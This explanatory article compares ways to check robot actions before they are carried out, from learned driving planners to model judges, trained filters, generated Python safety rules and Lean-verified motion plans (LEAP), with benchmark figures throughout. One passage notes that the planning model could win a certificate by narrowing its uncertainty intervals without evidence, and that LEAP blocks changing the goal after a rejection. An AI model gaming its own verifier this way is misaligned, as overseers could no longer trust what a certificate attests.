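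These results favour prompted models when the robot can wait for a response. HexaShell's simulator pauses while GPT-6 Astra chooses an action, but a real glass would keep rolling towards the edge of a table. Toropov had to adjust the set-up for the model's delays even in simple tests. A fast network or a simple rule is better for surprises that need a response within a fraction of a second, and of the two, the rule is the one people can check beforehand.

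### Writing and changing the rules

The labour of writing rules is a much weaker argument against them now that language models write the code. On tasks that had no program when the shared library was finished, COAP's coding agents reached an average success rate of 47% within 15 hours, without demonstrations. The strongest VLA on the leaderboard scored 4.7% on the same tasks after training on demonstrations. About 83% of the code that a new task runs comes from the library.

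Code is also easier to change without breaking something else. COAP's agents add new behaviour to shared functions as options that are off by default, so older tasks keep running as before, and tests check that they do. When a bowl kept slipping during fast movements, adding one line to limit the speed solved the problem. A VLA has no such line to edit, and training it on new tasks can make it worse at old ones. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which π0.5 learned five real tasks one after another, and its average score fell from 86.9 to 31.4.

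People still have to check what the models wrote. Nobody is likely to read 78,000 lines of robot code carefully, but HexaShell's notes are only about a page per task, and a person reviewed every one. The notes worked better than the huge toolset, but they are advice to GPT-6 Astra, not a program. The experiments with rules in prompts showed that a model can have the right rule and facts and still choose the wrong action. The most flexible system in the standings is therefore harder to verify than COAP, whose code at least stays the same between episodes.

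### Driving

In 2024, Tesla replaced the hand-written planning code in its driver-assistance software with a neural network. According to the release notes for version 12, a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++. Hand-written code would need separate rules for a van parked in the lane, a wobbling cyclist and a driver waving others through, and more rules for combinations of them. A network can instead be trained on human driving, which includes examples of all these situations.

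Waymo also relies on learned models to interpret the scene, predict what other road users will do and plan a path. Its December 2025 account describes a separate layer in the car that checks the paths the model generates. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which the layer can use in its checks.

Rules for such a check can be far simpler than rules for driving, because they only have to reject dangerous paths, not find good ones. They still depend on the car's estimate of its surroundings, so a path through a cyclist could pass if the sensors miss the cyclist. The two companies' choices don't establish which design is safer, because their cars differ in sensors, maps and the places where they drive.

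## Can each action be checked before the robot moves?

Any robot can divide its work the way Waymo's cars do. A generator proposes an action, and a checker compares it with a standard before the motors start. The generator can be a network that nobody understands, because the checker evaluates only the proposed action.

Checking each action before the robot moves avoids the size limits on verifying a whole network, because the checker only has to consider what the network is about to do now. But it doesn't show in advance how the robot will behave later, or whether it will find any action that passes.

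A checker can let a bad action through (a missed alarm) or block a good one (a false alarm). It is easy to reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. For example, a checker that rejects every action has no missed alarms, but it also blocks every good action.

What a pass means also depends on the checker:

| Checker | What a pass means |
|---|---|
| Another model's opinion | A second network judged the action to be sensible |
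| Trained filter | The action resembles those labelled good in training |
| Executable safety rules | No written condition was violated, as far as the robot could see |
| Proof against a stated model | The action meets every written constraint in every scene the robot considers possible |

### Another model's opinion

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) presents VEGAS, a method that uses one small vision-language model to propose household actions and another to evaluate them. At each step, the first model generates 16 suggested actions, each with a written reason. The second model generates five critiques of each suggestion, each ending in "yes" or "no", and the robot performs the action with the highest share of yes votes.

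The judge needed examples of mistakes, but collections of demonstrations contain very few. Singhi and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite successful runs as failures, in which the robot fetches the wrong object, puts an object in the wrong place, or skips a necessary step, such as opening the microwave before using it.

The trained judge raised the average success rate from 65% to 71% on LangR, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 44% to 49% on EB-ALFRED, another such set. The same model without this training did not help as a judge, with success rates of 64% and 44%. Extra suggestions therefore help only if the judge can tell good ones from bad.

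A judge can reject an action for reasons that nobody has written down as rules. In one example, the instruction is to put a "sports object" on the brown table, and the first model proposes picking up a sponge. The judge rejects this because a sponge is not a sports object, but a rule against collisions would have allowed it.

But the judge depends heavily on the first model's account of the scene. Singhi and colleagues also trained a judge that received only the proposed action and the written reason, without images. It did as well as the ordinary judge, which does receive images, on LangR and only slightly worse on EB-ALFRED (47.5%). If the first model writes that a closed fridge is open, a judge without images has little evidence to catch the error. On the EB-ALFRED tasks that identify objects by colour or shape, success fell from 48% to 41% with the ordinary judge. Singhi and colleagues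 suspect that current benchmarks contain few scenes where looking carefully would make a difference.

The main results are success rates, which don't measure how often the judge misses a bad action or rejects a good one. The judge also can't stop the robot, which performs one of the 16 suggested actions even if every vote on all of them is "no".

### A trained filter

A VLA outputs movements, so its checker has to judge movements. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that receives the instruction, the camera image, the robot's position and the next five movements. It outputs the probability that these movements are acceptable. If the probability is too low, the VLA generates new movements, up to five attempts.

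On the four LIBERO task sets, the filter raised the average success rate from 30.79% to 37.62%. Choosing at random among several candidates gave no consistent improvement, so here too the gain came from judging the candidates. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, and with the extra attempts, the average time per decision rose from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds.

In a separate test, the filter passed 2.00% of the bad movements and rejected 4.91% of the good ones. About 5% of the movements in the original data were labelled bad. At that rate, the filter would catch 49 of the 50 bad movements in every 1,000 but also reject about 47 of the 950 good ones, so almost half of its alarms would be false. False alarms do little harm when the VLA can try again.

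Despite the 2% miss rate, the robot still fails more than 60% of the time, partly because the filter can only choose among the movements that the VLA proposes. On the task set where the VLA was weakest, success rose from 1.1% to only 4.0%. If all five attempts fail the check, the robot carries out the one with the best predicted score anyway. It also doesn't check the first 20 steps of a task.

Another reason is that the labels depend partly on the rewards and failures that followed each movement, and partly on a critic, a network that predicts future reward. The miss rate therefore measures disagreement with these labels, not how often approved movements cause accidents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's estimates may be biased in unfamiliar situations, where a robot most needs a good check.

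The filter was more informative over a whole run than on a single movement. Sun and colleagues applied it to 60 successful and 60 failed runs. It approved at least 79% of the movements in every successful run and no more than 61% in any failed one. A robot could use a falling approval rate as a sign to stop and ask for help, even if no single rejection is convincing.

### Executable safety rules

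*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a checker that applies short conditions written in Python, which people can read, unlike the standard a trained filter applies. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and their properties, looks up similar past cases in a memory, and writes conditions that would make the action dangerous. An ordinary Python interpreter then evaluates them. If any condition is true, the robot doesn't perform the action.

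For example, turning on a microwave is harmless if it contains food and dangerous if it contains a metal fork. A fixed rule about turning on microwaves would forbid both or allow both, unless its author had anticipated the fork.

Some dangers depend on the order of actions. RoboSafe covers three cases:

- Something must happen first, such as removing the fork before turning on the microwave.
- Something must happen soon afterwards, such as turning off the stove within two steps.
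- Something must happen immediately afterwards, with no other action in between.

The checker compares the robot's recent actions with these requirements. If the robot is about to violate one, the checker inserts the missing action, and the robot then resumes its original plan.

The tests used three agents based on GPT-4o in a simulated home. The table gives their average results with no checker, with hand-written rules (AgentSpec), with a language model that judges each action (ThinkSafe), and with RoboSafe.

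| Checker | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| Hand-written rules | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| Model's judgement | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| Generated rules | 4.8% | 89.0% |

The hand-written rules missed most of the hazards, though they rarely interfered with safe tasks. The model's judgement caught nearly all the hazards but made the robot almost useless. When a single false alarm can end a task, the chance of failure grows with the number of steps, as it does with grounding errors. RoboSafe missed the fewest hazards and lowered performance on the safe tasks by only 7.2 percentage points.

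It did less well on dangers that develop over several steps. The share of safe plans for long tasks rose from 10% to 36.7%, but almost two thirds of the plans were still unsafe or incomplete.

Most of the hazards in these tests were actions the robot had been told to do, such as breaking a mug in the sink or pouring water on a laptop. The results are therefore good evidence that generated rules can stop a robot from obeying a harmful instruction, but weaker evidence that they can prevent accidents, in which the instruction is harmless and the robot makes a mistake.

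Python evaluates each condition exactly, but a vision-language model supplies both the condition and the facts. If the model overlooks the fork, the condition is false and the microwave starts. RoboSafe also saves each condition that runs without an error as an example for later use. A condition can be valid Python and still be wrong, so a mistaken one could be used as an example for writing new ones. However, a person can read the saved conditions and delete any that are wrong.

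### A proof against a stated model

LEAP, the system with the top RoboCasa365 score, starts from a written description of good actions, whereas the checkers discussed so far look for signs that an action is bad. Fan and colleagues point out that there are countless correct ways to pick up a mug. The robot can hold it by the handle or rim, at many points on either, and lift it along many paths. A VLA outputs one of these movements without any statement of what makes it correct.

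In LEAP, a language model writes that statement in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The robot then goes through five steps:

1. **Observe.** Cameras and depth estimates provide measurements. Uncertain quantities enter as intervals, such as a cup's mass of 0.32 to 0.40 kg. A quantity that nobody has measured remains unknown or keeps a prior estimate.
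2. **Write the constraints.** The language model states what the instruction requires, what physics allows and what the robot can do. It draws on a library of laws about geometry, contact, friction and motion. Lean rejects a constraint that mixes units, for example by adding a force to a length.
3. **Solve.** A conventional search program looks for a movement that satisfies the constraints. Preferences, such as a short path, affect only which valid movement it picks.
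4. **Verify.** Another program checks that movement against every constraint.
5. **Execute.** The robot carries out exactly the commands that passed.

The language model is used only in the first two steps and never chooses a joint position. It can misinterpret the scene or omit a constraint, but it cannot send an unchecked movement to the motors.

Each constraint is a formula c that must not be negative. Let q be the proposed movement and θ one possible scene, with a definite value for every uncertain quantity. The movement is certified if:

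c(q′, θ) ≥ 0 for every constraint c, every scene θ within the intervals, and every movement q′ close to q

The last condition is needed because a real arm never follows its commands perfectly. The verifier can't test all these scenes and movements one by one, so it uses interval arithmetic to calculate the lowest value each constraint could take anywhere in the intervals. It does this with whole numbers to avoid rounding errors.

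These bounds are conservative, like those on neural networks, so a movement that isn't certified may still satisfy the constraints. If the intervals are too wide to certify a movement, the verifier can test it on a sample of possible scenes and report how many satisfy the constraints. The user decides beforehand whether the robot may act on such an estimate.

### Will the cup slip?

One of the constraints for a simple pinch grip is:

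2μN ≥ mg

Two fingers press on the cup from opposite sides, each with force N. Friction lets each finger support a weight of up to μN, where μ depends on the two surfaces. The cup's weight is mg, where m is its mass and g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

Fan and colleagues use μ = 0.5 and a maximum force of 15 newtons, so the fingers can support 2 × 0.5 × 15 = 15 newtons. If the empty cup has a mass of 0.32 to 0.40 kg, and water doubles both figures, the verifier has to allow for the heaviest cup in each interval. If the cup might also be wet, with μ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, the verifier has to combine the heaviest cup with the lowest friction.

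| Cup | Mass | Friction μ | Lowest support | Greatest weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, dry | 0.32–0.40 kg | 0.5 | 15.0 N | 3.9 N | 11.1 N |
| Full, dry | 0.64–0.80 kg | 0.5 | 15.0 N | 7.8 N | 7.2 N |
| Empty, perhaps wet | 0.32–0.40 kg | 0.2–0.5 | 6.0 N | 3.9 N | 2.1 N |
| Full, perhaps wet | 0.64–0.80 kg | 0.2–0.5 | 6.0 N | 7.8 N | −1.8 N |

The grip passes in the first three rows. It might also work in the last row, because even the heaviest full cup would slip only if μ were below about 0.26. But the robot has no evidence that μ is higher than that, so the verifier does not certify the grip. The robot has to find out more or hold the cup another way.

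By this formula alone, a dry cup is safe to lift whether full or empty. LEAP nevertheless rejected a rim grip on the full cup because its complete model has further conditions, including one on torque, or turning force. When the fingers hold a cup by one side of its rim, most of its weight lies to the side of the fingers and tends to tip it. The instruction was to keep the cup upright, and LEAP allowed a tilt of no more than two degrees.

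A deeper grip resists tipping better. According to the model, the rim grip had to be 13 mm deep for the empty cup and 26 mm for the full one. A handle grip would have needed 43 mm of contact, but the bar was only 23 mm long. That left only a grip around the side of the cup. Changing the mass was enough to rule out the other grips, so the language model did not have to write a new rule about water. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the same arm directly, it put the gripper into the water.

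The cup demonstration shows only part of the method. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a person set the three grips on the empty cup. For the full cup, Lean checked a 3 cm lift, but a person then set a 6 cm lift and the gripper opening, and nobody verified either.

### How well LEAP's checks worked

In a fuller test on the same kind of arm, the robot had to put a ball in a bowl and then put the bowl on a plate. LEAP completed 13 of 15 trials, and GPT-6 Astra completed 5 when it chose one target position at a time.

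Fan and colleagues also ran 200 episodes of LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that exposes memorised movements. Claude Opus 5.5 was the language model in every row.

| Method | All tasks | Spatial tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the movements | 48.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| LEAP, one attempt | 61.5% | 82.0% | 34.0% |
| LEAP, one new plan allowed | 95.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |

The checks alone did not make the robot reliable. With one attempt, LEAP failed in 77 of the 200 episodes, even though the robot could carry out only plans the verifier had admitted. Either an admitted plan didn't work, or the program found no plan that passed the checks. Observing the scene again and replanning corrected 67 of the 77 failures. This suggests that many of them came from the robot's information about the scene rather than the laws of physics it used.

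These comparisons also don't isolate the benefit of checking, because LEAP differs from the direct model in how it represents the scene and finds a movement, as well as in checking that movement. Running the solver's movements without verifying them would show how many failures the verifier prevents.

A more direct test used movements recorded by people operating the arm by remote control. They made 30 attempts at the ball tasks, 15 successful and 15 not. Before each recording was replayed on the robot, LEAP and GPT-6 Astra predicted whether it would succeed. LEAP got all 30 right, and GPT-6 Astra got 2 right.

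GPT-6 Astra's score is a poor baseline. Answering "success" every time would have given 15 correct answers, and reversing each of GPT-6 Astra's answers would have given 28. Such a low score may have a cause other than poor judgement. LEAP's result is still far above 15, but 30 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%. The failures that Fan and colleagues describe are also fairly obvious, such as a gripper that misses the ball or never lifts the bowl. A cup slipping slowly from a wet grip would be harder to predict from the arm's movements.

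More false alarms appeared in a larger collection of recordings from AgiBot robots, where a program, not a language model, wrote the constraints from the recorded data. The check rejected 58 recordings, and the 28 that had video all showed the robot completing the task. In one, the recorded wrist position jumped 20 cm between two frames while the camera image stayed the same, so the recording was wrong and the robot's real movement was fine.

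Other false alarms occurred because the recordings did not include the size of the container into which the robot dropped objects, so the program had to estimate it from where earlier objects had landed. With three recordings to learn from, the check accepted 87.3% of new recordings for one task and 66.7% for another. With 100, it accepted about 98% for both. When the first task involved different objects, the acceptance rate fell to 88.2%. Even an exact check can therefore reject good movements if it relies on a poor estimate.

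### What a certificate leaves out

Fan and colleagues list four things a certificate does not cover: whether the intervals contain the true scene, whether the robot follows its commands closely enough, whether the constraints hold between the points the verifier checked, and whether real contact follows the chosen laws.

The first problem is grounding. Water in a transparent cup is hard to see. If the robot mistakes a full cup for an empty one, it will use a mass of 0.32 to 0.40 kg, and the verifier may certify a grip on the rim. The proof is correct for every cup in that interval, but the full cup is heavier. Wider intervals make this error less likely, but the verifier can then certify fewer movements.

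The language model sets the width of each interval. If the verifier rejects a plan, the model may revise its beliefs and constraints before trying again. Ideally it would look more closely first, but it could also get a certificate by narrowing an interval without good evidence. LEAP prevents one such shortcut by not letting the model change the goal after a rejection.

The original goal can still be wrong. Each goal constraint quotes the part of the instruction it is meant to express, so the two are easy to compare. But if someone says "clear the table" and the model writes that every object must end up off the table, a movement that sweeps the mugs onto the floor satisfies that constraint. The verifier would reject the movement only if another constraint protected the mugs, and LEAP uses only the constraints that the model and the library supply.

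A certificate is still useful after a failure. Each plan comes with a record of the constraints and intervals it passed, which a VLA doesn't provide, so an investigator can compare that record with what happened. If the cup weighed 0.8 kg, the belief about its weight was wrong. If it weighed 0.4 kg and slipped, the fault may be in the friction value, the contact law or the arm's movement.

Fan and colleagues also mention two drawbacks of the approach. The robot can only handle tasks that the library's laws can describe, so folding a shirt would need laws for cloth. Changing a law means rebuilding the checker.

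### Cheaper proofs about software

Writing proofs used to be a bigger obstacle than any of these. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), formally verifying software historically took experts years. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

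The proofs start from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

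This is the same division of labour as in LEAP. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that they came to a billion lines, which is too much for anyone to read. Because Rocq checks every step, people need to read only the statement of what Claude proved and the model it assumed.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of the company's software into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 corrections, including some for timing errors like the one that stopped the Remote Agent. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But they argue that it does not establish that the software is correct, and that the hard part is now choosing the right specification,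 model and assumptions. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, also warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

Making proofs easier to produce would help most with the parts of a robot that are ordinary code, such as COAP's programs or the software that checks a VLA's movements. Trying to prove that the program never crashes would have exposed the bug in the kitchen robot's lettuce function, which failed if there was no countertop. It would have missed the rule that took a mug back out of the cabinet, because that rule ran without error. To catch that mistake, someone would first have to write down that a mug should stay where it belongs.
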